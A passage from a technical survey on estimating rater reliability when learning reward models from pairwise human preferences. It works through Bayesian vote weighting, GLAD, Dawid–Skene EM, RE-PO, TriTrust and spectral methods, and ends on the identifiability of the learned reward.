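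In another simulation, which does bear on the formula, they replaced one of four raters with one who was reliable except for reversing a random quarter or half of their judgments. The scaled model gave this rater a β near zero or slightly positive, so it reduced the rater's influence without reversing any labels. The correctness model describes this rater more naturally, with a q of about 0.75 or 0.5.

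### How much one vote should count

Correctness probabilities also give a rule for combining votes when several raters judge the same pair. Suppose that exactly one of the answers is right, that both are equally likely to be right before anyone votes, and that q_k is the chance that rater k names the right one. A vote for A is q_k/(1 − q_k) times as likely if A is right as if B is right. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds on A by that ratio, and a vote for B divides them by it. If the raters' errors are independent, the ratios simply multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each vote has the weight

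log(q_k/(1 − q_k))

A rater who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 and a weight of 2.20. One who is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 and a weight of 0.41. If five 60% raters vote against one 90% rater, their joint odds are 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6, which is less than 9, so the 90% rater is right with a probability of 54%. A sixth opponent raises the joint odds to 11.4 and lowers that probability to 44%. A rater who votes at random has a weight of zero. A rater who is right 10% of the time has a weight of −2.20, so their vote for A counts as a vote for B.

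The rule changes slightly when even a perfect rater can be wrong. In Crowd-BT, at a gap of 2, a vote has weight 1.42 if the rater's q is 0.9 and 0.31 if it is 0.6, so one rater with q = 0.9 outweighs four with q = 0.6 but not five. In the scaled model, a vote's weight is β_k times the size of the gap, so one rater with β = 1 counts as much as two with β = 0.5, whether the pair is easy or hard.

*Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024), which infers image labels from non-experts' votes, states that the log-odds rule assumes that labelers act independently and that each has a fixed accuracy that does not depend on which label is true. Independence matters most when the less accurate raters are numerous. If all six opponents misread the instructions in the same way and always vote together, their votes provide no more evidence than one vote, and their joint weight should be 0.41 instead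 of 2.43.

A rater's accuracy often depends on the true label. A cautious rater might call 95% of harmful prompts harmful, but also 30% of harmless ones. A "harmful" answer from this rater multiplies the odds that the prompt is harmful by only 3.2, while a "harmless" answer multiplies the odds that it is harmless by 14. A confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each reported label for each true one, captures this difference. It needs two parameters per rater for two labels and 20 for five labels, because each of the five rows contains four free probabilities.

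### Questions that are hard for everyone

A fixed accuracy also ignores the fact that some questions are harder than others. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, gave every item a parameter of its own. Their method, GLAD, assumes that

P(rater k labels item j correctly) = σ(β_k·e_j)

where e_j is the easiness of the item and is always positive. At an easiness near zero everybody guesses. As the easiness grows, every rater with a positive β_k approaches certainty, and every rater with a negative one approaches certain error.

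The benefit is clearest in one of the paper's simulations, in which 50 labelers judged 1,000 images. Everyone was always right on the easy half, while on the hard half good labelers were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4% for a method that models ability but not difficulty and 11.2% for majority vote. Averaged over all images, a good labeler is right 97.5% of the time and a bad one 77%, so a model with one accuracy per person gives a good labeler's vote three times the weight of a bad one's. On the hard images, where the votes disagree, it should have 18 times the weight. GLAD can attribute everyone's success on the easy images to their low difficulty, so its estimates of ability depend on the hard ones.

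The gain also appeared with real workers. Twenty people recruited online judged whether smiles in 160 photographs were spontaneous or social, a distinction that even certified experts find difficult. GLAD agreed with two such experts on 78.1% of the photographs, compared with 71.9% for majority vote.

GLAD and the scaled model have the same form. In a pairwise comparison, the size of the reward gap takes the place of e_j, and its sign takes the place of the true label. The scaled model therefore doesn't have to estimate a separate difficulty for each pair. But it treats every pair with a large gap as easy, and some of them are hard. For example, one legal answer may be far better than another because it cites a statute that is still in force, which a lay rater would not notice. With an easiness parameter for each pair, the model could treat this one as hard despite the gap.

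Such flexibility requires many more parameters. Suppose 40 raters make 250 comparisons each, 10,000 in all. Either basic model adds 40 parameters to the reward. If five raters judge each pair, there are 2,000 pairs, and giving each pair an easiness parameter raises the number to 2,040. Each easiness is then estimated from five labels. If each pair has only one label, there are 10,040 rater and easiness parameters but only 10,000 labels.

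GLAD also assumes that a rater who is better than another on one item is better on all of them, because the ratio between two raters' log-odds is β_1/β_2 for every item. It therefore can't represent an interaction, such as one rater being better on medical questions and another on legal ones. *Exploiting Structure in Crowdsourcing Tasks via Latent Factor Models*, by Ruvolo, Whitehill and Movellan, who had also helped create GLAD, later listed the inability to model interaction effects as a shortcoming of existing methods.

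### Expertise that depends on the subject

Modelling specialists requires β_k to depend on the question. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) replaces the fixed number with β_k(A, B), which depends on the pair being compared. The paper defines each function by hand as a bell curve that peaks at 1 at the rater's speciality. In the simplest such curve, β falls to 0.37 at one unit of distance from the speciality and to 0.02 at two. A rater judging a pair with a reward gap of 4 would then be right 98% of the time at the speciality, 81% at one unit away and 52% at two.

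They tested the idea with four simulated raters on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a figure walk. When a randomly chosen rater answered each question, the average final scores over five runs were 396 for pole balancing and 259 for walking. When the rater with the highest β for that question answered, the averages were 756 and 890. The pole-balancing scores varied widely, with standard deviations above 330 in both conditions, so the walking result is more convincing.

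These gains show how much it can help to know which rater is good at what, but not whether an algorithm can learn this, because the algorithm was given the true expertise functions. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that these functions would not be available for real people. The gains also came from choosing who answers, not from weighting the answers differently afterwards. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) also studies whom to ask when each rater's β_k is known, but its β_k is a fixed number for each rater.

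The experiment also showed that all raters may have a low β for a pair when one answer falls within one person's speciality and the other within somebody else's. Choosing a different rater cannot solve this problem, so Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried to avoid such pairs by comparing similar behaviours. This alone helped slightly in the walking task but reduced the pole-balancing score from 756 to 580, possibly because comparisons between similar behaviours are uninformative. When they also favoured pairs on which several reward models disagreed, the scores were 794 and 939.

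According to Hosseini and colleagues, *Improving Reward Learning by Estimating Annotator Expertise* (Czempin and colleagues, 2025) learns a neural reward and a context-dependent β_k together from the preferences, so nobody has to specify who is good at what. Its main setting assumes that no rater is adversarial and restricts β_k to zero or more, so the model can ignore a rater on some topic but cannot reverse their answers. Czempin and colleagues choose which version of the trained model to keep by checking it on a trusted subset of the data, so some reliable labels must exist from the start.

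Liu and colleagues describe two simpler ways to let reliability vary. One gives each rater a separate β for each type of question. In the project with 40 raters, ten topics would require 400 parameters, each estimated from 25 comparisons if the topics came up equally often. Even if the right answers were known, an accuracy of 80% measured on 25 comparisons would have a standard error of 8 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for all 250 of a rater's comparisons. The estimates for single topics would therefore be too noisy to distinguish a good rater from a mediocre one.

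The other way makes β depend on characteristics of the rater, such as background or demographic information. This needs only one coefficient per characteristic, perhaps ten in all, and provides a first estimate for a rater who has not yet judged anything. But it assigns the same β to two people with the same characteristics, even if one of them clicks at random. A developer could combine this estimate with a correction for each person, which would add one parameter per rater.

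### Scoring each judgment instead of each person

Even experts sometimes judge poorly within their own field, and many datasets don't record who gave which label. Some methods therefore estimate the reliability of each judgment instead of each rater. For example, the rationality adjustment by Horter and colleagues uses a language model to detect cognitive biases. It adds only two tunable numbers to the reward model, because the language model supplies the information about each judgment.

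RAPL, which Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan proposed in 2025, also estimates how reliable each preference judgment is and, as Hosseini and colleagues describe it, uses the estimate to weight that judgment when fitting the reward. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* explains that people may lack the knowledge or time to check an answer, so their feedback can differ from what they would prefer if they could judge properly. It therefore adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how well the feedback is expected to match those true preferences. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models gave more value to factual accuracy than existing methods did.

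Reliability can also depend on measurable features of the comparison. Xu, Ye and colleagues, in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the probability of a reversed label vary between comparisons. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, describe that model as a logistic regression, so it needs one coefficient per feature. They note that its guarantee holds only if the regression describes the reversals correctly.

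Luo and colleagues themselves make no assumption about what causes an error. They give each comparison i its own weight w_i, and model the probability of the observed label as

w_i·σ(Δr_i) + (1 − w_i)·σ(−Δr_i)

where Δr_i is the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, as implied by the policy in DPO. This is the correctness model with a separate parameter for each judgment. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, ½ makes the label irrelevant, and 0 reverses it.

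For 10,000 comparisons this means 10,000 weights, one per label. Without a restriction, the model could fit almost any reward to the data by treating every label that conflicts with it as reversed. Luo and colleagues prevent this with a penalty on −log w_i, which is zero when w_i = 1. Training starts with an ordinary DPO fit. The algorithm then measures how strongly each label contradicts the fitted policy, relative to the typical spread of the margins. Labels that agree with the policy or contradict it only mildly keep a weight of exactly 1, while stronger contradictions lower the weight. The penalty stops growing beyond a certain point, so repeated rounds can bring the weight of a strongly contradicted label down to exactly 0, and the policy then trains on the reversed label. The method relies on most labels being right and on the first fit being roughly right.

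In their language-model experiments, flipping 10% to 30% of the labels did not reduce the share of comparisons the trained model won, and that share was higher than for DPO trained on the unflipped labels. The best recent competing method did equally well. Some other methods for single judgments are more limited. ROPO, for example, can discard a comparison but cannot reverse it.

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every method of this kind. Suppose the true reward is known and a label is as likely to be reversed as not. One label on a pair with gap Δr then leaves a chance of at least

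1/(1 + e^|Δr|)

of misjudging whether it was reversed. That is 12% at a gap of 2 and 0.25% at a gap of 6. Among 10,000 comparisons with a gap of 6, the best possible method would still misjudge about 25 labels on average. To find every reversed label, the gaps have to grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is about 9.2 for 10,000. On close calls, a single label can never show whether its author made a mistake.

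Knowing who gave the label adds evidence, because the same person's other answers show how often they slip. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2025) uses this for language models. Building on Crowd-BT, it models each rater's reliability and infers for each label the probability that it is correct. Under the correctness model, Bayes' rule gives this probability as

q_k·σ(Δr_i) / [q_k·σ(Δr_i) + (1 − q_k)·σ(−Δr_i)]

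Each judgment gets its own score, but the only parameters to estimate besides the reward are the 40 values of q_k. Suppose a label contradicts the current reward by 4 points. The probability that it is a faithful report is 64% if the rater has q = 0.99, but only 3% if the rater has q = 0.6.

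## How are the raters' parameters and the reward learned together?

That formula depends on both the reward and q_k, and developers know neither at the start. To judge a rater, they have to compare the rater's labels with the right answers, but finding those answers requires knowing which raters to trust. Gold items, which are test questions whose answers the developers already know, would solve this problem, and Shejole and colleagues point out that Crowd-BT relies on them for its starting values. But gold items cost money, and open-ended requests often have no answer key. Developers can instead start with a rough guess about the answers, use it to judge the raters, use those judgments to improve the guess, and repeat.

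### Two steps in turn

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed in 1979 how to do this for labels that fall into a few categories, using expectation–maximisation (EM), an algorithm that alternates between inferring hidden quantities and updating parameters. The hidden quantities are the true labels, and the parameters are the raters' confusion matrices, in which C_k(l|t) is the probability that rater k reports label l when the true label is t. The algorithm also keeps a probability γ_i(t) that the true label of item i is t. A simple way to start is to treat each item's majority label as true, setting γ to 1 for that label and 0 for the others.

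The maximisation step updates the raters. If the true labels were known, C_k(l|t) would be the share of label l among the items of true label t that rater k has judged. Since they are not, each item counts in proportion to its probability:

C_k(l|t) = [sum of γ_i(t) over the items that k labelled l] / [sum of γ_i(t) over all items that k labelled]

An item with a 70% chance of belonging to category A counts as 0.7 of an item in row A and 0.3 of an item in row B. This step also sets π(t), the overall frequency of true label t, to the average of γ_i(t).

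The expectation step then updates the answers by Bayes' rule:

γ_i(t) ∝ π(t) × [product of C_k(label given by k | t) over the raters who judged item i]

The symbol ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. With two labels and one accuracy per rater, this is the log-odds rule for combining votes.

Suppose raters A, B and C compare the same 100 pairs. They are unanimous on 60 pairs, while A disagrees with the other two on 4, B on 6 and C on 30. To keep the arithmetic short, give each rater a single accuracy and assume that either answer is equally likely to be the better one. Taking the majority as right gives A an accuracy of 96%, B 94% and C 70%. On the four pairs where A stands alone, the odds in favour of B and C are then

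(0.94/0.06) × (0.70/0.30) / (0.96/0.04) ≈ 1.5

so B and C are right with a probability of 60%, not 100%. This means that A may have been right on some of those pairs, which raises A's accuracy in the next round and lowers the accuracies of B and C. The probability that B and C are right against A falls below 50% in the fifth round and settles at 34%. The final accuracies are 98%, 92% and 67%. EM started from the majority vote and ends by overruling it on four pairs, because A's record on the other 96 is so much better than C's.

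### Settling the labels before training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* applies this procedure to comparisons of chatbot answers, in a method called RGPO. Raters can choose answer A, answer B or a tie, so each rater's confusion matrix has three rows and three columns, with six free probabilities. The tie column shows whether the rater avoids taking sides. An evasive rater might call 80% of true ties a tie, but also 60% of pairs with a clear winner. A tie vote from this rater multiplies the odds of a true tie over a win for A by only 1.3. For a decisive rater who also recognises 80% of true ties but calls only 5% of the other pairs a tie, the factor is 16.

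Once EM has converged, RGPO gives each pair its most probable label and drops the pairs labelled as ties, because DPO needs a winner and a loser. On MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters, EM labels 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% for an unweighted vote. The paper reports that DPO training took 19% less time per pass through the data and attributes this to a cleaner signal. But dropping the extra ties also left 19% fewer pairs to train on, which would by itself explain the shorter time.

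RGPO also gives more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. It computes the share of votes for each answer, leaving out ties and weighting each vote by the rater's reliability score. From these shares it calculates the entropy H, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. With s = 1 − H, the pair's term in the DPO loss is multiplied by

½(tanh(s) + 1)

For five equally reliable raters this gives the following weights.

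| Vote | Agreement s | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 4–1 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 3–2 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Even split, such as 2–2 with one tie | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The weight therefore runs only from 0.50 to 0.88. A unanimous pair counts about 1.7 times as much as a 3–2 pair, and a completely divided vote has more than half the weight of a unanimous one. A steeper curve, such as tanh(2s), would separate the pairs more by raising the top weight to 0.98.

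The reliability score in this calculation is the average of the three diagonal entries of the confusion matrix, which are the rater's chances of recognising a win for A, a tie and a win for B. It is not the same as q_k. A rater who answers without looking has three identical rows, so the diagonal entries add up to 1 and the score is one third. The agreement calculation still counts this rater's vote a third as much as a perfect rater's, whereas the log-odds rule would give it no weight. EM can treat a reversed rater's vote for A as evidence for B, but the agreement calculation still counts it as a vote for A. As a result, a reversed rater who in effect confirms the verdict makes the pair look more disputed.

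Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, also settle the labels before fitting a reward, but with a single calculation instead of repeated rounds. They code each vote as +1 or −1 and compute the covariance between every two raters, a measure of how far their votes go together. If raters make independent mistakes and either answer is equally likely to be better, the covariance between raters j and k is

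(2q_j − 1)(2q_k − 1)

In the example, A and B agree on 90 pairs and disagree on 10, so their covariance is 0.80. The covariance is 0.32 for A and C and 0.28 for B and C. The only positive numbers with these pairwise products are 0.96 for A, 0.84 for B and 0.33 for C. They correspond to correctness probabilities of 0.98, 0.92 and 0.67, the same as the EM estimates. With more raters, there are more products than unknowns, and the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix gives approximate values. This eigenvector is the set of weights that best reproduces the matrix's main pattern, and each rater's entry in it is the weight of their vote. Researchers call the method spectral because it uses this eigenvector.

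These weights are roughly proportional to 2q_k − 1, not to the log-odds of q_k, so very accurate raters get too little weight. B and C have a combined weight of 1.17 against A's 0.96, so the spectral vote matches their label on the four pairs where EM matches A's. But the method needs no starting guess and has no settings to tune. Chhan and colleagues used it with simulated crowds of 7, 11 or 15 raters, each of whom labelled every pair. They assume that most raters share one idea of good behaviour. This assumption also determines the sign of the eigenvector, since reversing all its entries would fit the covariances equally well.

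### The reward model as a second opinion

RGPO and the spectral method don't use the content of the answers, so they can only check a vote against other votes on the same pair. They can't do this if every pair has a single label. Suppose again that either answer is equally likely to be better. A rater who is correct with probability q then votes for A with probability ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½, whatever q is, so the votes carry no information about q. This matters in practice because very few public preference datasets have several labels for each pair, as *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* notes.

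Joint estimation checks each label against the reward's prediction. A reward fitted to thousands of other comparisons predicts which of two answers should win, so developers can check a label even if nobody else has judged the pair. In the expectation step, the prediction σ(Δr) replaces the overall frequency π(t). Raters then don't need to judge the same pairs, provided that the reward model generalizes from one pair to another.

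In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021) had eight simulated trainers tell an agent whether its moves in a small version of Pac-Man were right or wrong. The agent also learned from the points it scored, so EM could compare each trainer's verdicts with the agent's own estimate of the best move. The trainers were right between 20% and 90% of the time, and the estimates of all eight accuracies converged to the true values. When the agent learned from one trainer at a time, a trainer who was right 20% of the time helped about as much as one who was right 80% of the time. RLHF usually has no such points, so the raters' feedback has to be checked against a reward learned from that same feedback.

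*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a training procedure for language models, using the correctness model. Let p_i be the probability that the current policy gives to the reported order of the answers in comparison i. With DPO, p_i = σ(Δr_i), where Δr_i is the implicit reward gap. The expectation step combines p_i with q_k by Bayes' rule to get c_i, the probability that the report is right.

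The maximisation step has two parts. One trains the policy on both possible orders, weighted by their probabilities:

L(π) = − Σᵢ [c_i·log p_i + (1 − c_i)·log(1 − p_i)]

The other sets q_k to the average of c_i over all of rater k's labels, so a rater whose reports are estimated to be right 80% of the time gets q_k = 0.8.

Suppose a rater reports that A beats B, but the model gives this order a probability of only 0.2. If the rater has q = 0.9, the report is right with probability

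0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18/0.26 = 0.69

For a mediocre rater with q = 0.6, the same calculation gives 0.12/0.44 = 0.27, so this rater's label, unlike the good rater's, does not outweigh the model's estimate.

A label can pull the reward towards the reported order even when the report is probably wrong. The pull on the reward gap has a strength of c_i − p_i. This is 0.49 for the rater with q = 0.9 and 0.07 for the one with q = 0.6, whose report is probably wrong. Ordinary DPO would use 0.80 for both. Whenever q_k is above ½, c_i is larger than p_i, so the rater's labels can lose nearly all their influence but do not reverse the pull. For a rater with q = 0.1, the report has a probability of 0.03 of being right, and the pull is −0.17, away from the reported order.

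Recomputing every q_k after each change to a large language model would be slow, so Cao and colleagues instead move q_k after each small batch, a tenth of the way towards the average c_i of the rater's labels in that batch. If the batch contains only the label above, the good rater's q falls from 0.90 to 0.88. They start every rater's q_k at 0.9, which did better on their main benchmark measure than 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55.

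The starting value matters because the model initially treats all raters alike. DPO begins with the policy equal to its reference, so every reward gap is zero, every p_i is 0.5 and every c_i is 0.9. The first updates therefore pool the labels, with some allowance for error. The policy's preferences can conflict with some raters' labels more than others' only as the reward gaps move away from zero.

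The procedure also works with training losses other than DPO's. Cao and colleagues define p_i as σ(loss if the label were reversed − loss for the label as reported), which recovers the Bradley–Terry model when the loss is DPO's. They acknowledge that this definition changes what the policy is trained to do when the loss does not come from a probability model.

The confidence scores can flag doubtful labels. In one example, the prompt asked for the topic of a text as a number and nothing else. Both answers gave the right number, but the one labelled as better then invented a long series of further texts and classified them, some wrongly. The procedure gave this label a 3.7% chance of being right. Because the dataset did not record who gave each label, all labels shared one q, so the low score reflects how the model scored the two answers rather than any rater's record.

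Joint estimation can therefore also make an error that settling the labels first avoids. If the reward becomes biased towards long answers, raters who prefer long answers will agree with it more often, receive a higher q_k and strengthen the bias. Cao and colleagues prove that the updates lead to each rater's true q_k, but only if the model's probabilities are already exactly right, which is what training is meant to achieve. They warn that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels, though they saw no sign of this with models already trained to follow instructions. When they added known amounts of noise to one rater's labels, the estimates stayed close to the true values, both with that rater alone and with a second rater whose labels they left unchanged.

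### Learning a signed β_k in small steps

The raters' parameters and the reward can also be estimated without EM. TriTrust-PBRL, a method by Hosseini and colleagues, uses the scaled model σ(β_k·Δr) and learns β_k by gradient descent, the same process of small corrections that trains the reward network. β_k, which they call trust, starts slightly above zero for every rater and may become negative.

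Let y be 1 if the rater picked the first answer and 0 otherwise. Each comparison then pushes β_k by an amount proportional to

(y − σ(β_k·Δr)) · Δr

The bracket is the difference between what the rater did and what the model expected of them. Suppose the first answer is better by 2 and β_k is currently 0.5. The model expects the rater to pick it 73% of the time. If the rater does, the push is 0.54 upwards, and if not, it is 1.46 downwards. These balance exactly when the rater picks the better answer 73% of the time. A rater who does so more often gains trust, and one who does so less often loses it. The average push depends on the kind of rater and on the current trust:

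| Current β_k | Reliable rater (right 88% of the time) | Random rater (50%) | Reversed rater (12%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.76 | −1.52 |
| 0.5 | +0.30 | −0.46 | −1.22 |
| 0 | +0.76 | 0 | −0.76 |
| −1 | +1.52 | +0.76 | 0 |

Trust in a reliable rater rises until it reaches 1. A random rater's votes contradict any prediction other than 50%, so trust moves towards 0 from either side, and the average update there is zero. For a reversed rater, the average update at 0 is still downwards, so trust becomes negative and stops at −1. Once trust is negative, β_k·Δr has the opposite sign from Δr, so the rater's vote for the worse answer counts in favour of the better one.

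This describes only the average update to trust while the reward stays fixed. In training, small batches make the updates noisy, and the reward changes along with the trust. Hosseini and colleagues set the reward of every output to zero at the start. The reward gaps between outputs are then all zero, so trust hardly changes at first, and every rater has the same influence on the reward. The majority's labels therefore determine which outputs the reward first favours, and the raters are then judged against that reward.

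Plain gradient descent on the reward and the raters' parameters together trains badly, so the method adds several corrections. One controls the size of β_k, the trust placed in rater k. A label's effect on the reward is proportional to β_k, so with a starting value of 0.01, labels would barely change the reward. Later, the trust in a consistent rater could grow without limit, and a few surprising labels from that rater could dominate an update. The method therefore squeezes every trust value into the range from −1 to 1, then divides it by the largest absolute value among the raters. At the start every rater's value is 1, so the first step is an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

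Another correction reduces the influence of random raters faster, because they continue to disturb the reward while their trust is still falling. It multiplies each rater's share of the reward loss by a confidence weight, which is the absolute value of their trust divided by the group's average. If three raters have a trust of 1 and a fourth has 0.2, then on close calls a label from the fourth affects the reward a fifth as much as one from the others without this weight, and a twenty-fifth as much with it. A reversed rater with a trust of −1 keeps full weight, because only the absolute value counts. This was the stabilising step whose removal made the simulated walking robot level off at a much lower score.

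Because the confidence weight depends on trust, gradient descent could lower the reward loss by shifting weight away from raters with high losses. A careful rater who happens to judge many close calls has a high loss on nearly every label, because close calls are hard to predict, and would lose trust just for being given hard pairs. Hosseini and colleagues therefore use two losses. The reward loss includes the confidence weights and treats all trust values as constants. The trust loss leaves out the weights and treats all reward gaps as constants. Both updates happen in the same training step, but trust now changes based only on how well a rater's choices match the reward.

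In simulations where no two raters judged the same pair, three reliable raters ended with an average trust of about 0.88 and one random rater ended near 0. When a reversed rater replaced the random one, the reliable raters averaged about 0.84 and the reversed rater about −0.84.

### Exact updates for a fixed list of items

Gradient descent needs a step size, and a poor choice can make training slow or unstable. Some methods for scoring a fixed list, such as 28 image generators or a few hundred texts, need no step size because they use formulas that give the best new parameter values directly.

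Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that rater k makes an informed judgment with probability w_k and otherwise tosses a coin:

w_k·σ(Δr) + (1 − w_k)·½

This is the correctness model with q_k = (1 + w_k)/2, so w_k = 0.8 corresponds to q_k = 0.9. The hidden quantity is whether each judgment was informed. If the current scores give the reported order a probability of 0.2, the judgment was informed with probability 0.62 when w_k = 0.8 and 0.09 when w_k = 0.2. Each win then counts towards an item's score in proportion to this probability.

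Aczel and colleagues get an exact formula for the scores by treating each comparison as a race between the two items. The arrival times are random, and the better item tends to arrive first. With a suitable distribution of arrival times, the chance of winning equals σ(Δr). Treating these times as additional hidden quantities turns the score update into a simple ratio of weighted wins to weighted comparisons.

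The method also pulls the estimates for raters with few labels toward a prior, which works like imaginary earlier comparisons. Suppose the prior is worth eight informed judgments and two coin tosses. A rater with 5 real comparisons, of which one appears informed, gets w_k = (1 + 8)/(5 + 10) = 0.6 instead of 0.2. A rater with 50 comparisons, of which ten appear informed, has the same raw proportion but gets 18/60 = 0.3.

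Since w_k can't be negative, q_k can't fall below ½, so the method can ignore reversed raters but not learn from them. Aczel and colleagues found such raters among unscreened participants, some of whom agreed with the final ranking less than half the time. The restriction also prevents the method from mistaking an unlucky rater for a reversed one, which may matter more than learning from reversed raters when most participants have made fewer than 40 comparisons.

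Shejole and colleagues found exact updates for the scaled model, which allows negative values of β_k. The difficulty is that σ(β_k·Δr) has no simple maximum. They add a hidden number to each comparison, called a Pólya–Gamma variable, chosen so that the logarithm of the probability becomes a quadratic function. The expectation step replaces this variable with its average, which for z = β_k·Δr is

κ = tanh(z/2) / (2z)

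The average is ¼ when z = 0 and shrinks as the predicted outcome becomes more certain. If d_i is the score of the winner minus the score of the loser in comparison i, the best new value for the rater is

β_k = Σ d_i / (2 Σ κ_i·d_i²)

where the sums run over that rater's comparisons. Suppose all gaps are 2 in size and β_k is currently 1, so κ = 0.19. A rater who picks the better item 88% of the time stays at 1. One who picks it half the time moves to 0, and one who picks it 12% of the time moves to −1, each in a single update. The item scores come from an equally direct calculation, a system of linear equations. The maximisation step alternates between raters and items until neither changes, and the next expectation step follows.

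If the current scores are wrong, a direct formula can move a rater's parameters all the way to the wrong values in a single update, whereas a small gradient step moves them less. A neural reward model has no list of separate scores to solve for, so the linear equations are not available and the reward would need gradient steps anyway.

### Repeated labels, convergence and reversed raters

None of these methods is certain to find the best combination of raters and answers. An objective is convex if it is shaped like a single bowl, so that moving downhill always leads to the lowest point. According to *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (Shah and Zhou, 2014), no existing objective for inferring answers and worker abilities together was convex. In the scaled model, for example, reversing the sign of every reward and every β_k leaves all predictions unchanged, so two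 opposite solutions fit equally well. Halfway between them, all rewards and all β_k are zero and every prediction is 50%, which fits worse. If the objective were convex, the halfway point would fit at least as well as the two solutions.

No round of EM makes the observed labels less probable, but EM may stop at a local optimum, a solution that is only the best among those nearby. Shejole and colleagues show that their maximisation step amounts to recovering a table of all the products β_k·r_j, with one row per rater and one column per item. If there are enough comparisons and both raters and items are drawn at random, every local optimum of that step is close to the best one. This guarantee covers each maximisation step separately, so the whole sequence of steps may still end at a local optimum.

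EM's steady improvement is still useful in practice. In tests by Aczel and colleagues, a gradient-based version of Crowd-BT failed to converge when there were only one or two raters. On a dataset of more than 100,000 comparisons, Crowd-BT took about 15 minutes per run, while their EM method took a few seconds, even though the Crowd-BT program was more heavily optimised.

| Method | Several labels per pair? | Convergence | Reversed raters |
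|---|---|---|---|
| *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* | Needed | Steady climb to a local optimum | EM can reverse their votes, but the agreement weight does not |
| Chhan and colleagues | Every rater labels every pair | One direct calculation for the labels | Negative weight |
| Cao and colleagues | Not needed | Steady climb with exact updates, no such guarantee with small batches | q_k below ½ reverses them |
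| Hosseini and colleagues | Not needed | No guarantee, relies on stabilising steps | Negative β_k |
| Aczel and colleagues | Not needed, but items must recur | Steady climb to a local optimum | Ignored |
| Shejole and colleagues | Not needed, but items must recur | Steady climb, with a near-optimal solution to each maximisation step under random assignment | Negative β_k |

A developer's choice of method usually depends on the first column. If several people have judged each pair, estimating the correct labels before training the reward model keeps that model's errors from distorting the estimates of the raters, and the cleaned labels work with any training method. If each pair has one label, only joint estimation can learn anything about the raters. For a reward model that must score new outputs, the choice is then between the methods of Cao and colleagues and Hosseini and colleagues. Both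 can learn from reversed raters, but only as long as the learned reward is not itself reversed.

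## What must be assumed for the estimates to be right?

Developers who learn about the raters and the reward from the same labels have no correct answers to check them against, so they rely on assumptions. They assume that each comparison has one true answer, which Cao and colleagues define as the label people would give if they made no errors. They assume that raters make these errors independently and that each rater behaves in the same way throughout. They also assume that raters who follow the intended reward outnumber those who systematically oppose it.

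More data cannot test the assumption that each question has a single true answer. If two groups of raters want opposite things, their labels look exactly like those from a mix of reliable raters and raters who reverse the true answer. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) defines the truth as the majority's opinion when a question is subjective. The assumptions of independence, stability and a reliable majority are about how raters behave, so it is possible to work out what happens when they fail.

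### Different rewards that predict the same choices

The scaled model σ(β_k·Δr) predicts choices from the product of β_k and Δr, so the labels can't determine either factor on its own. For example, a rater with β = 1 picks the better answer 88% of the time when the reward gap is 2, as does a rater with β = 0.5 when the gap is 4. Doubling every reward and halving every β_k therefore changes no prediction, and neither does negating every reward and every β_k.

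The ambiguity of scale does little harm, because doubling the reward has the same effect on the policy as halving λ, which developers have to tune anyway. They only need a convention that stops the numbers from drifting. Hosseini and colleagues set the largest absolute value of β_k to 1. After each round of EM, Shejole and colleagues shift the rewards to average zero, rescale them to a root-mean-square of 1, and adjust the β_k to compensate. This convention does not determine the sign, because the negated reward also averages zero and has the same root-mean-square, although they describe the result as a unique solution.

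If the sign is wrong, the policy learns to produce the answers that the intended reward scores lowest. Checking the model on held-out labels cannot detect this error, because the reversed reward and reversed β_k together predict each rater's choices exactly as well as the correct ones do.

The correctness model has the same problem with signs, because replacing r with −r and every q_k with 1 − q_k changes no prediction. The scale of its rewards is fixed in principle, because reward gaps must add up. Suppose X is better than Y by 1, Y is better than Z by 1, and the rater has q = 0.9. This rater picks X over Y 68.5% of the time and X over Z 80.5% of the time. If q were 1 and each gap were 0.78, the rater would still pick X over Y 68.5% of the time, but would pick X over Z 82.5% of the time. Unlimited data would distinguish these two cases, but a few hundred comparisons of X and Z would not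 do so reliably.

### What the comparisons can determine

Hosseini and colleagues prove that scale, sign and a common shift are the only ambiguities in the scaled model if two conditions hold. The first is that comparisons connect all the outputs: it must be possible to get from any output to any other through a chain of compared pairs, using only raters whose β_k is not zero. The second is that shared pairs connect the raters. Two raters are directly connected if both have judged the same pair and its two outputs differ in reward, and a chain of such connections must join all raters with a nonzero β_k. Any two solutions that predict the same choices are then related by

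r′ = a·r + b and β′_k = β_k/a

where a is any number except zero and b is any number. A negative a reverses the sign.

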